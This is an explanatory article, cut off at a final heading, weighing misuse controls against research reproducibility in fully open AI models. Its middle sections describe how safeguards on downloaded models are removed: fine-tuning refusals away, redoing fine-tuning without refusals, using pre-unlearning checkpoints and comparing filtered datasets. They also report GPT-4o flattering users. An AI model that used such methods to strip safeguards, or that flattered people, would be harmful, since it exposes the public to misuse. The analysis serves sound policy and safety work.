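# Misuse controls and research reproducibility in fully open AI models

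## What a fully open model is and where misuse can be controlled

A fully open AI model is one whose makers publish the finished model along with its training data, its training code and usually a series of copies saved during training. Anyone can download such a model, run it, examine its internals and keep it. Researchers value this because another group can run the same experiment on exactly the same model years later. However, the makers cannot choose who uses the model, see what people do with it or take it back. The companies behind the best-known AI products, such as ChatGPT and Claude, instead keep their models on their own servers, and outsiders send requests to them.

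Most of the debate concerns language models. A language model writes one token (roughly a word or part of a word) at a time, computing how likely each possible next token is given the text so far and then picking one. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model's predictions fit a very large body of text. Current models have billions of weights, and the largest have trillions. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights from one moment in training.

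After the main training run, developers usually fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a much smaller set of examples. Fine-tuning can change a model's manner, skills or limits without retraining it from scratch. Refusal training is usually a kind of fine-tuning in which the developer trains the model on harmful requests paired with refusals until it declines similar new requests.

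### Degrees of openness

AI models range from those that nobody outside the company can access to those that are fully open. The table follows the seven levels of openness in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of research on AI risks chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, with Olmo 3 as the example of a fully open model.

| Level | What outsiders get | Example |
|---|---|---|
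| Fully closed | Nothing | Flamingo (Google) |
| Hosted access | An app or website | Midjourney v7 (Midjourney) |
| Programming interface | A way to send requests from their own software | Claude 4 (Anthropic) |
| Interface with fine-tuning | The same, plus fine-tuning for their own needs | GPT-5 (OpenAI) |
| Open weights | Weights to download and run | Llama 4 (Meta), DeepSeek R1 (DeepSeek) |
| Weights, data and code, with restrictions | Everything, under a licence that limits use | BLOOM (BigScience) |
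| Fully open | Everything, with no limits on use | Olmo 3 (Ai2) |

A closed model is one that outsiders can use only through the provider's website or programming interface. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whatever else the developer publishes or withholds. Fully open models are a small subset of open-weight models. These categories are slightly simplified. The OECD page *Balancing innovation, transparency and risk in open-weight models* treats openness component by component, since a developer can, for example, publish the code that runs a model but withhold the weights.

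Olmo 3 shows what the open end looks like in practice. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute in Seattle, released it in November 2025 in two sizes, with 7 billion and 32 billion weights. Ai2's *Olmo 3* announcement uses the phrase "model flow" for what the institute published, meaning the whole path from raw text to finished model. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, the technical report, itemise it:

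- the weights of the finished models, which include a base model, a version for step-by-step reasoning and a version for chat, and all the intermediate checkpoints;
- the training data for every stage, including the mix of about 6 trillion tokens for the main run and the larger pool of 9 trillion from which Ai2 drew it;
- the code for processing the data, training the models and testing them;
- the logs of the training runs.

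Ettinger and colleagues put the cost of training the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model at $2.75 million, assuming about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 specialised processors at a rental price of $2 per processor-hour. Not every group can afford to repeat this training, even with the method published, and Ai2 supplies smaller samples of the data for groups with less computing power.

In November 2026, the Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi published a newer and much larger release, *K2-Horizon* (2026). It includes six models, 380 checkpoints and 21.6 terabytes of training data, and the largest model has 375 billion weights. For the later training stages, the institute supplies the software that generates the data rather than the data files. Rerunning it will probably produce similar but not identical examples, so Olmo 3 is the more complete release in this respect.

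By contrast, outsiders can run and modify Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, but they cannot inspect the text it was trained on or train it again. K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, nearly ninety times as many as the larger Olmo 3, and the download is 1.56 terabytes, according to the programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. Moonshot released the weights in July 2026 with a technical report and, as The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) describes, parts of the software it uses to run large models. The model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, puts code and weights under the company's own licence and lists no training data.

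K3 is also the stronger model. Moonshot AI reports that K3 scored 76.5 on Toolathlon-Verified, a test of how well a model uses software tools. The largest K2-Horizon model scored 65.3.

### What counts as open source

Developers and journalists often call all downloadable models "open source". The Open Source Initiative has the best claim to the term, because it has long maintained the standard definition of open-source software. In 2024 the non-profit published a separate definition for AI, which requires that everyone be free to use a system for any purpose, study it, modify it and share it. To make this possible, the developer must provide the parameters (the weights and other settings), the complete code for training and running the system, and what the definition calls "data information".

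To meet the data information requirement, the developer must describe all the training data, including its origin and how the developer selected and filtered it, in enough detail that a skilled person could build "a substantially equivalent system". The developer must also list the data that is publicly available or on sale, and where to get it. Some data may stay private. Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* gives medical records as the main reason, because a stricter rule would shut open-source AI out of any field where the law forbids sharing the data. A model can therefore be open source under the definition without being fully open, because outsiders may have only a description of some of the data.

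When volunteers tested models against the definition, Ai2's earlier OLMo, Pythia, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5 passed. Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral's Mixtral were among those that failed. BLOOM would probably have passed with different legal terms. The Initiative treats these results as part of drafting the definition, not as certification of the models.

Few prominent releases meet the standard. The September 2026 edition of Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* covers sixteen notable open releases and finds that none includes the data recipe the definition requires. The finding suits Mozilla's cause, since it campaigns for open software and is working to make open training data more common. The report also mistakenly presents the finding beside the ten criteria of the Initiative's older definition for software, which has no clause on training data.

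The result looks sound, because a separate count agreed with it. The analyst firm RedMonk (2026) reviewed 40 downloadable models and found no open-source AI among them, though it noted borderline cases such as IBM, which documents its training in detail but withholds the code. Half of the 40 had a licence that the Initiative approves, so an approved licence is not enough to make a model open source. A licence sets what people may do with the files they receive, but the developer decides which files to release.

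*What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) scored 41 releases, including fully open models, on 24 criteria for how well the developer documents the main training run. All 14 releases in the open-source group gave access to the training code and enough information to rebuild the data, while none of the 27 open-weight releases gave either. Islam and Zaman acknowledge that this split is partly built in, since they used much the same facts to sort the models into groups. Olmo 3 met 17 of the criteria, and the open-weight DeepSeek-V4-Flash met 3. Yet none of the 14 open-source releases met the requirement for reporting how much of the training text was in each language, and only three met it for subject matter. Outsiders can work out these proportions from the data, but they have to do that analysis themselves.

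### Where a provider can stop a harmful request

Suppose someone asks a closed model to write ransomware, a program that locks other people's files so that the attacker can demand payment.

A provider can start controlling misuse before the model receives a request. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) notes that a company serving a model over a network can authenticate users, limit how many requests they send and block them at any time. Next, an input filter, typically a separate and smaller model, screens the text for signs of misuse. If a request passes the filter, refusal training may lead the main model to decline it. If the model starts to comply, an output filter can still block the response before the user sees it. Some providers also have a fallback that passes suspicious requests to a different model.

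Moonshot AI encountered these controls while comparing Kimi K3 with closed rivals on 80 programming tasks, some about cybersecurity. It reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 went to a fallback on 13 tasks and refused one, and that the cybersecurity guard on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for ten refusals. The controls therefore also affect legitimate work such as benchmarking.

The provider can also act after sending an answer. It can keep logs, look for suspicious patterns across many requests and suspend accounts. It can change the filters for every user at once or, as a last resort, withdraw the model.

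None of these layers is reliable alone, so developers combine them. Even then, sophisticated attackers got past the safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts, according to the second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). But when a model runs on a company's servers, the company can record these attempts and act on them.

Now suppose that the sender has downloaded the same model and runs it at home.

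| Control point | Closed model | Same model on the user's own computer |
|---|---|---|
| Account check | Provider can identify, limit or turn away the user | Gone |
| Input filter | Provider screens the request | Gone, unless the user installs one |
| Refusal training | Model may decline | Remains, but the user can undo it |
| Output filter | Provider screens the answer | Gone, unless the user installs one |
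| Monitoring | Provider can log and review use | Gone |
| Suspension | Provider can close the account | Gone |
| Withdrawal | Provider can shut the model down | Gone; existing copies keep working |

Only refusal training and data filtering still work after a model is downloaded, because both shape the weights themselves. In data filtering, the developer removes dangerous material before training so that the model never learns it. Both measures have to withstand users who can alter the model by fine-tuning it. Websites that host models, such as Hugging Face, can also remove a model's download page. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* rates this as a real obstacle for casual users but a weak one for determined people, who can find another copy.

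The size of a model also affects how far its use can be controlled. Solaiman and colleagues estimated that running Llama 3.1, a model with 405 billion weights, took at least eight processors at about $25,000 each. Kimi K3 is roughly seven times as large. Most people who want to use it will go through a hosting company or rent machines in a data centre, and both normally require an account. The host, rather than the developer, therefore has some control over how the largest models are used, though users can change hosts. The smaller Olmo 3 runs on a laptop, with no host involved.

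Releasing the weights is therefore the step that matters for control. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), a paper on release decisions, also places its critical boundary at the release of the weights. Olmo 3 and Kimi K3 are alike in the right-hand column of the table, although Ai2 published its data and training code and Moonshot did not. Whether data and code help a malicious user in some other way is a separate question.

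### Reproducibility and replication

The data and code do make a difference for research, and to see where, it helps to distinguish reproducing a study from replicating it. (Some disciplines use the two terms the other way round.) Suppose a team reports that a model gives men and women different legal advice. The study is reproducible if someone else can put the same questions to the same model with the same settings and compare the answers. To replicate it, another team tests the claim with new questions and perhaps other models. A result can reproduce perfectly and still fail to replicate, for instance because it depended on the wording of the original questions.

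Reproducing a result requires the same model, but one product name can cover several versions. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, count three dated versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o. Researchers can use such a dated version, called a snapshot, only until the provider shuts it down. Downloaded weights do not change, so Blankvoort (2026), in *The benefits of open-source AI*, recommends that researchers work with models they can keep a copy of. Even then, the answers may vary slightly, because hardware, software versions and numerical precision affect a model's output. Michaelov and colleagues advise researchers to record all three.

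Open weights are enough for that kind of rerun, but not for checking a claim about training, such as that a certain kind of text taught the model a certain skill. Checking such a claim means training again without that text, which requires the data and the code. The Open Source Initiative concedes that even a system's creators find training hard to repeat reliably, but a researcher with the checkpoints doesn't have to start from scratch. With Olmo 3, a researcher can resume training partway, change one thing and compare the result with Ai2's model.

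## The argument that control weakens after release

Researchers can use the released files to retrain Olmo 3, but anyone else can use the same files to alter it, and Ai2 cannot stop them. The case against open release rests on this loss of control. Most people who make this case write about open-weight models, but it also applies to fully open models.

### What the developer gives up

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. Outside testers found that the new version flattered people excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the old one. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. If gpt-oss-120b had shown the same fault, OpenAI could have taken down its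 download page, but every existing copy would have kept working.

Limiting who may download a model does not keep it under control, because recipients can pass it on. Meta intended its first LLaMA model only for approved researchers, but the weights leaked in March 2023 and soon circulated on file-sharing networks. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, conclude from this case that weights given to a large group may in effect be public.

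The developer also cannot see what people do with their copies. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that the developer could ask hosting services, which know what models their customers are using, to watch for misuse. Outside those services, according to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, oversight depends heavily on users being open about what they do, and criminals will not be. Casper and colleagues note that researchers studying harm also struggle to follow where open-weight models spread and what people use them for. A short list of recorded incidents is therefore weak evidence that little misuse is happening.

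Anyone with a model's weights can retrain it until it stops refusing, whereas someone attacking a closed model has to find wording that gets past its safeguards. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight language models to disable their safeguards. They argue that enough fine-tuning will undo any model's safeguards, so developers can at most make the work slow and expensive. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report from the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, cites research in which harmless fine-tuning also weakened a model's safety training by accident, often without standard tests detecting it.

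Some providers of closed models let customers fine-tune the models through an API, and researchers have removed safeguards that way too. But the provider can inspect the customer's training examples and close the account.

Finally, a developer cannot repair a flaw in copies that it does not control. It can publish a corrected version, but according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it cannot guarantee that anyone will switch. Products that other companies build on the faulty version inherit the fault. Often several groups in different countries have modified a model in turn, which makes it hard to establish who introduced a problem. The report adds that attackers can study an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones, so some of the damage may fall on companies that never released their models' weights.

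### Judging a model without its safeguards

The developer of a closed model can reasonably test the whole product with its filters and refusals on, because they will be on when people use it. If the tests miss something, the developer can fix it later. The developer of a downloadable model has to assume that some users will remove the refusals, so the tests need to cover what the model can do once they are gone. Bengio and colleagues therefore say that open-weight models need more testing than closed ones.

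The same reasoning implies that testers should consider what capabilities an attacker could add. A model that is poor at writing malicious software might become good at it after fine-tuning on the right examples. The developer also makes the release decision only once, while methods for improving a finished model keep getting better, so a careful test needs some margin.

Data filtering is a partial exception, because a model that never learned how to culture a dangerous virus still lacks that knowledge after an attacker removes its refusals. Filtering can therefore strengthen the case for release much more than refusal training does. Only experiments can show how well filtering holds up when an attacker supplies the missing material.

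Nobody seriously disputes that release is irreversible, but the argument is weaker as a case for closed models. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that a closed release is safe, since its safeguards fail too. Thieves could also steal its weights, although Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case as of December 2025. The argument also depends on safeguards being easy to remove. If undoing refusal training took as much compute as training a new model, it would be reasonable to judge a model with its refusals in place.

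### What data, code and checkpoints add

All of this follows from publishing the weights. A fully open release includes more than the weights, and some of the extra material might help an attacker. There seem to be no published measurements of how much it helps, so any estimate has to be based on how training works.

Özcan and colleagues distinguish repurposing a model, which requires its weights, from rebuilding it from scratch, which requires its data and code. Most attackers only want to repurpose a model. Rebuilding the larger Olmo 3 would cost millions of dollars and produce roughly the model that Ai2 already gives away.

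Checkpoints from before refusal training save an attacker little work, although they seem the most useful because the model has not yet learned to refuse anything. A model at that stage mostly continues whatever text it receives, so an attacker would have to fine-tune it before it followed instructions reliably. Anyone who can do that can probably also fine-tune the refusals out of the finished model. Many open-weight releases, such as Meta's Llama 3.1, also include a version from before refusal training.

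Earlier checkpoints matter much more if the developer has used unlearning, which trains a model that has already picked up dangerous knowledge until it can no longer use it. An attacker who can download a checkpoint from before the unlearning doesn't need to undo anything. The developer of an open-weight model can keep that checkpoint private, but publishing it is part of what makes a release fully open. Publishing every checkpoint therefore makes unlearning close to useless. Filtering dangerous material out of the data before training starts avoids the problem, because then no checkpoint has been trained on it.

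Training code adds less, because free fine-tuning software is easy to find and works on most popular models. The developer's fine-tuning examples are somewhat more useful. An attacker could delete the refusals from them, repeat the fine-tuning on the earlier checkpoint and get a capable assistant that never learned to refuse. That might work slightly better than stripping refusals from the finished model, but it takes more effort.

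The training data is mostly text that was already on the web, so publishing it usually gives an attacker little. The exception is a record of what the developer removed, which can help an attacker substantially. Suppose a developer removes papers about dangerous viruses and then publishes both the original collection and the filtered one. Anyone can compare the two to find the papers the developer considered most dangerous, then use them for fine-tuning. Filtering code with a detailed list of banned terms would help in a similar way. A developer can avoid this by publishing only the filtered collection, but then outsiders cannot check whether the filter removed the right things.

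Publishing data also helps people who work on safeguards. Casper and colleagues describe studies in which filtering the training data greatly reduced what a model knew about biological weapons and related topics, and one in which filtering seemed not to work on gpt-oss. They find the difference hard to explain, partly because developers often don't say how much they filtered. With a fully open model, researchers could examine the training data themselves.

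A fully open release gives an attacker little more than an open-weight release of the same model, unless the developer relied on unlearning or published the material it filtered out.

### Marginal risk

An irreversible release does no harm if the model cannot do anything dangerous, or if criminals can already do the same things without it. Kapoor and colleagues therefore proposed judging open models by their marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds beyond that of closed models and older technology such as web search. A model's explanation of how a disease spreads adds no marginal risk if the same explanation is on Wikipedia.

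Their framework borrows from computer security and has six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out, how, and with what resources.
2. Establish how much of this harm happens without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters and criminal law.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the harm despite those defences.
5. Consider how easily defenders could respond to the added harm.
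6. State the assumptions and the uncertainty.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found the analysis incomplete in six. They stress that the incomplete studies aren't necessarily wrong, but are insufficient to show that open models had increased the risk.

They also applied the framework to two threats themselves. They judged the marginal risk low for tools that search software for security flaws, because attackers had used such tools for years and defenders could use the new ones too. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because users could fine-tune an open image model on photographs of a particular person, after which people with no special skills could produce the images on a phone or laptop. The developers of both kinds of model had given up the same control, so the difference in risk came from the threats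 and the defences against them.

The judgement about security flaws dates from February 2024 and rests on the assumptions that defenders will keep better access to the best tools and that progress in AI will not greatly favour attackers. It needs redoing as models improve.

### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. Suppose scammers in one country send 1,000,000 messages a month without any help from AI. Email filters stop 90% of them, 1% of the people who receive the rest pay up, and each victim loses $500. The monthly loss is

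messages × share that gets through × share of recipients who pay × loss per victim

= 1,000,000 × 0.10 × 0.01 × $500 = $500,000, from 1,000 victims.

A research institute is considering releasing a weak, fully open model. The model would affect scams only by helping each scammer write 20% more messages. If no other open model exists, the release raises the number of messages to 1,200,000 and the number of victims to 1,200. The marginal harm is 200 victims and $100,000 a month.

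Now suppose another company has already published a stronger open-weight model. It helps scammers write 60% more messages, and the messages are more convincing, so 0.15% of recipients pay. If every scammer uses it, they send 1,600,000 messages a month, 2,400 people pay, and the monthly loss is $1.2 million. No scammer has a reason to switch to the weak model, so releasing it does not increase the loss.

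Some scammers might not be able to run the stronger model, perhaps because it needs expensive hardware while the weak one runs on a laptop. Say these scammers send a tenth of the original messages. Before the weak model comes out, they find 100 victims a month and everyone else finds 2,160. Afterwards, the scammers who can't run the stronger model write 20% more messages and find 120 victims. The weak model's marginal harm is 20 victims and $10,000 a month.

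| Situation before the release | Victims a month before | Victims a month after | Added loss a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| No open model exists | 1,000 | 1,200 | $100,000 |
| All scammers use a stronger open-weight model | 2,400 | 2,400 | $0 |
| Most use it, but some can run only the weak model | 2,260 | 2,280 | $10,000 |

The model and its missing safeguards are the same in each row. Its marginal harm is lowest where the total harm is highest, and this odd result is the source of the main objection to the measure.

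Defenders can also change the result. Suppose no other open model exists, and email companies use the weak model to improve their filters, which then stop 92% of messages instead of 90%. Of the 1,200,000 messages, 96,000 get through and 960 people pay, fewer than before the release. Small changes in assumptions about defence can turn an estimate of added harm into one of reduced harm, so step five of the framework deserves as much attention as the attack itself.

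### The accumulation objection

Bengio and colleagues object that many small increases can add up to a large one, even if each release looks acceptable when assessed. In the scam example, a rule might let developers release any model that adds no more than 10% to the current number of victims. If each release adds the full 10%, the first raises the number from 1,000 to 1,100, the second to 1,210, and the eighth to about 2,140. The number of victims has then more than doubled without any developer breaking the rule.

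Each release also makes the next one easier to justify, because it becomes part of the existing risk. Özcan and colleagues observe that one company can freely publish, with minimal evaluation, a model that another would consider too dangerous. Under a simple marginal test, the more careful company can then cite that release to justify its own, so the least careful developer sets the standard for everyone.

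Kapoor and colleagues say that analysts can measure marginal risk against other baselines, including hypothetical ones, as well as against the world as it is. An assessor could therefore reply by fixing the baseline at a certain date. If the baseline stays at 1,000 victims, the second release in the series already exceeds the 10% limit, because it brings the total increase to 21%.

A fixed baseline causes its own problem, however. Suppose a ninth developer wants to publish a model so weak that no scammer would use it. With this model released, there would still be over 1,100 more victims than the original 1,000, so the release would fail the test, even though blocking it would prevent no scams. The moving baseline correctly measures the marginal effect of one release, and the fixed baseline the total effect of all of them. A regulator needs the total to decide whether to tighten the rules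 for strong models or spend more on defence, and the marginal figure to decide whether a particular release matters.

Whether risk accumulates also depends on how fast defences improve. The filters in the series above never improved. If they had caught a larger share of messages after each release, the number of victims might have stayed level.

The objection shows that marginal risk cannot be the only test, and Kapoor and colleagues do not claim it is. They say their framework does not weigh a release's benefits against its risks or cover unforeseen dangers.

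### How far behind open models are

Marginal risk depends heavily on what else people can download and how far ahead closed models are. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured this gap in days. For each major open-weight model, Raschka looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached the same score on an index of general ability.

On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. These lags grow by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model, so Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. The method compares only public releases, so companies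 may have had equally good models in private for longer.

Other estimates of the general gap are similar or somewhat larger. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that it averaged four months from January to May 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an older analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months on tests with private ones. Developers can prepare a model for questions they have seen, so the private tests may measure the gap more accurately.

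Open-weight models lag further in cybersecurity. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the leading open-weight model on Epoch AI's tests, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, scored as well as the best closed models had 6–7 months earlier. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), puts the lag at 4–7 months for slightly older models, down from 6–10 months through most of 2025.

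Events in 2026 show how a delay of a few months can help defenders. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complete attacks on software by itself, and gave it only to selected organisations. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that these defenders found more than 10,000 security flaws before attackers had anything comparable. By September, GLM-5.3 could also build complete attacks, and anyone could download it. Fasano and colleagues got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests, using simple techniques that failed against Claude. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Zhipu, but Epoch AI also found the model capable of serious attacks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page summarises an experiment in which GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox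 browser that were public but had not yet reached users into working attacks on six versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each.

How much harm this adds is disputed. Nathan Lambert, who writes a newsletter on open models, had argued that even an open-weight Mythos in April would have sped up existing trends without changing the kind of risk people face. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, written after a wave of security flaws was disclosed in October, Lambert (2026) largely stood by this view but admitted being nervous about it. Lambert points out that the Firefox attack works only if the victim visits a website the attacker has set up, so finding a flaw is just one step towards causing harm. That is a fair point about a single attack, but it is less reassuring if the model can also help with the other steps.

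Nobody seems to have measured how far fully open models as a group lag behind closed ones, but they are clearly further behind than open-weight models. A rough estimate can be made from K2-Horizon, whose biggest model came out in November 2026 and scored well below Kimi K3, a July release, on using software tools. By Raschka's measure, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind closed models at its release. These gaps suggest that the biggest K2-Horizon model was at least six or seven months behind the best closed models, though the comparison with Kimi K3 relies on a single test, so the true lag could be quite different. Olmo 3 is a year older and much smaller, and is probably much further behind.

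For most kinds of misuse, a new fully open model resembles the weak model in the lower two rows of the table. An attacker who can run Kimi K3.1 Pro or GLM-5.3 gains little from it. It could still add risk if it were unusually good at one dangerous task, or if it let people do on ordinary laptops what had previously required a data centre. The comparison would also change if companies stopped publishing strong open-weight models, because fully open models might in time catch up with the best open-weight models already available.

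## What a scientific claim requires of the model behind it

The main reason to accept the added risk of an open release is that researchers cannot do some kinds of work properly on a closed model. How much openness they need depends on what they want to claim, and Michaelov and colleagues have worked out the requirements for the most common kinds of claim.

Michaelov and colleagues are concerned with claims that apply beyond a single session. If a paper reports that a model solves 80% of a set of puzzles, readers assume that the model would do about as well on similar puzzles next month. Researchers evaluate what a model does, compare it with other models, and, in interpretability work, try to find out why it behaves as it does. Closed models make all three tasks harder because of problems that Michaelov and colleagues call versioning, credit assignment and information restriction.

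### Versioning

Other researchers can build on a result only if the name in the paper still refers to the same model. ChatGPT changes regularly, and OpenAI has not always announced the changes or made them for all users at once. Some products also adapt to a user's past conversations, so two researchers may be testing different systems on the same day. A new version may not behave much like the old one, because even adding more training text of a similar kind can change a model's abilities abruptly.

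Snapshots help only while they remain available, and researchers can easily overlook that a study depends on one. Blankvoort points out that researchers increasingly use one language model to grade another's answers, and that the grader is often closed. If a company retires the grader, even a study of a fully open model can become impossible to repeat.

A provider could largely solve the problem by letting users choose an exact version, keeping that version available for long enough and giving credible assurances that it stays the same. Michaelov and colleagues know of no provider that does all three. Authors can still report the version and date they used, so that later readers at least know when not to expect the same behaviour.

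### Credit assignment

A closed product usually contains more than a language model. The provider may put hidden instructions (a system prompt) before the user's question, let the model search the web or use a calculator, or filter the answer. If the product does well at arithmetic, outsiders cannot tell whether the model did the calculations itself or used a calculator.

Safety tests have the same difficulty. In *UniSAFE* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle both text and images, none of the open models showed signs of a working safety filter, while the leading commercial ones did. GPT-5 produced harmless results more often than Gemini 2.5, but mostly by refusing. Some of the commercial refusals were written by the model, and others were error messages from the system around it. Ranking the models by these scores compares filtered products with unfiltered models, and adding a filter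 to an open model might close part of the gap.

Providers could offer the bare model, as OpenAI did with the original GPT-3. If they don't, researchers can study the whole product, but then they cannot say why it does better or worse than another. Researchers who download the weights can run the model by itself.

### Information restriction

A closed product usually shows only the finished text, although much of the useful information is in the token probabilities behind it. Michaelov and colleagues describe a test in which a camper who forgot her pillow stuffs an old sweater with something instead. Leaves would work and water would not, though neither is the most obvious word. A researcher with the weights can check whether the model gives "leaves" a higher probability than "water". The text alone may show that the model's most probable word was "clothes", but not how it ranks the other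 two.

Asking the model in words which ending makes more sense also tests its skill at answering questions. That favours larger and more heavily fine-tuned models, so it may overrate closed ones. Asking a model how confident it is has a similar weakness, because the figure it writes down may not match the probabilities it computed. A hospital testing a model for diagnosis would want those probabilities to see how close the second most likely disease came to the first.

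Some programming interfaces give the probabilities of the words the model wrote. Michaelov and colleagues found no interface since those for GPT-3 and Jurassic-1, both now retired, that gave probabilities for words the researcher chose. They also know of no closed model that gives access to its internal states, the numbers it computes in turning a question into an answer.

### Which claims need which files

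The table follows their conclusions, with a last column drawn from the checklist they offer to authors and reviewers.

| Kind of claim | Is a closed model enough? | Are open weights enough? | Are data or training code needed too? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some system can do this (an existence proof) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Here is a solution that others can check | Yes | Yes | No |
| This model performs at this level | Only if the provider solves versioning | Yes | Sometimes, for claims about general ability |
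| This model is better than that one | Only if versioning and credit assignment are solved | Yes | Sometimes, for more than a ranking on one test |
| The model's outputs show why it behaves this way | Only if all three problems are solved | Yes | Often, to rule out other causes |
| The model's internal workings show why | No | Sometimes | Sometimes |

In their summary, Michaelov and colleagues rate open weights as sufficient for explaining behaviour from outputs (the fifth row), but in their checklist they ask for enough information about the training data to exclude other explanations. The checklist is the better guide. Suppose a model recommends men more often for engineering jobs, and a researcher blames the way it was fine-tuned. The original training text might have had the same slant, and the researcher cannot tell that from the weights alone.

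Explanation needs more evidence than evaluation because different processes can produce the same output. Zhao, Pham and Vincent (2026), in *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling*, borrow the philosopher Carl Craver's example of two sticks marked with logarithmic scales, which can multiply numbers, though most people multiply differently. Similarly, a language model that reproduces human behaviour in a simulation may do so through a completely different process than people use.

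Training data can matter even when a claim is only about a test score. The data may have included the test questions, in which case a high score partly measures memorization. Researchers can check for this in a fully open model by searching its training data.

### The prime-number test

A 2023 dispute over one small experiment shows several of these problems. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5. One task was to say whether a number is prime. In the first version of the paper, GPT-4 identified 97.6% of 500 primes in March and 2.4% in June (Scientific American, *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*). Many readers took this as proof that GPT-4 had deteriorated.

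Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor noticed that all 500 numbers were prime, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. For their reanalysis, *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, they gave the snapshots 500 composite numbers, each the product of two primes above 30. The March version of GPT-4 called almost all of them prime, and the June version called almost all of them composite. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that neither version could do the task and that only the default guess had changed. They argued that a model's capabilities come mostly from its long initial training and stay about the same, while later fine-tuning can change its behaviour a great deal.

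Chen and colleagues then added 500 composites to their test, picked at random between 1,000 and 20,000. GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. If the March version of GPT-4 did as well on the primes as it had in the first test, the published percentages for GPT-4 work out roughly as follows.

| GPT-4's correct answers | March | June |
|---|---|---|
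| 500 primes | 488 | 12 |
| 500 random composites | about 352 | 499 |
| All 1,000 numbers | 840 | 511 |

The June column fits the reanalysis, since that version labelled nearly every number composite, but the March column fits less well. The March version correctly labelled about 70% of the random composites but almost none of those that Narayanan and Kapoor had picked, probably because random composites are easy. About 95% of the composites in that range have a factor below 30, and many are even or end in 5. The March version could apparently identify many of these, so the claim that neither version could do the task is true only of hard numbers.

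Chen and colleagues also traced most of the drop to how GPT-4 responded to their prompt's instruction to think step by step. Its answers averaged 638 characters in March and about four in June, roughly the length of "[No]". Without that instruction, the two versions scored 59.6% and 51.0%, which narrowed the gap from 33 percentage points to 9. Narayanan and Kapoor confirmed that the June version skipped the steps, but doubted that the March version had actually carried them out. In one answer, the March version listed every divisor it needed to try, then gave a result without dividing by any of them.

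This much was possible without the weights because Chen and colleagues had published their questions and the model's answers, and the snapshots were still running. Researchers could have settled several remaining questions if they had had the weights.

Comparing the two sets of weights would show within minutes whether the model itself had changed or only something around it. The model's output probabilities would show whether the June version had lost the ability to tell primes from composites or had only shifted its guess. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it gave the answer "prime" a probability of 30% for primes and 5% for composites. It would call every number composite, but a researcher who could see the probabilities could separate the two groups perfectly. If it gave 5% to both, it would produce the same text but be unable to tell primes from composites without working through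 the steps.

With the weights, a researcher could also have started the June version's answer with the first line of the calculation, let the model continue, and checked whether its accuracy recovered. Anyone with the weights could repeat the experiment today. According to Michaelov and colleagues, neither GPT-3.5 version in the study is still available.

Researchers could not have learned from the weights why the guess flipped. Narayanan and Kapoor suggested that one version might have been fine-tuned on more questions about primes and the other on more questions about composites. Testing this would require the fine-tuning examples, and ideally checkpoints from before and after fine-tuning, which only a fully open release would provide.

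### Misuse filters as a hidden variable

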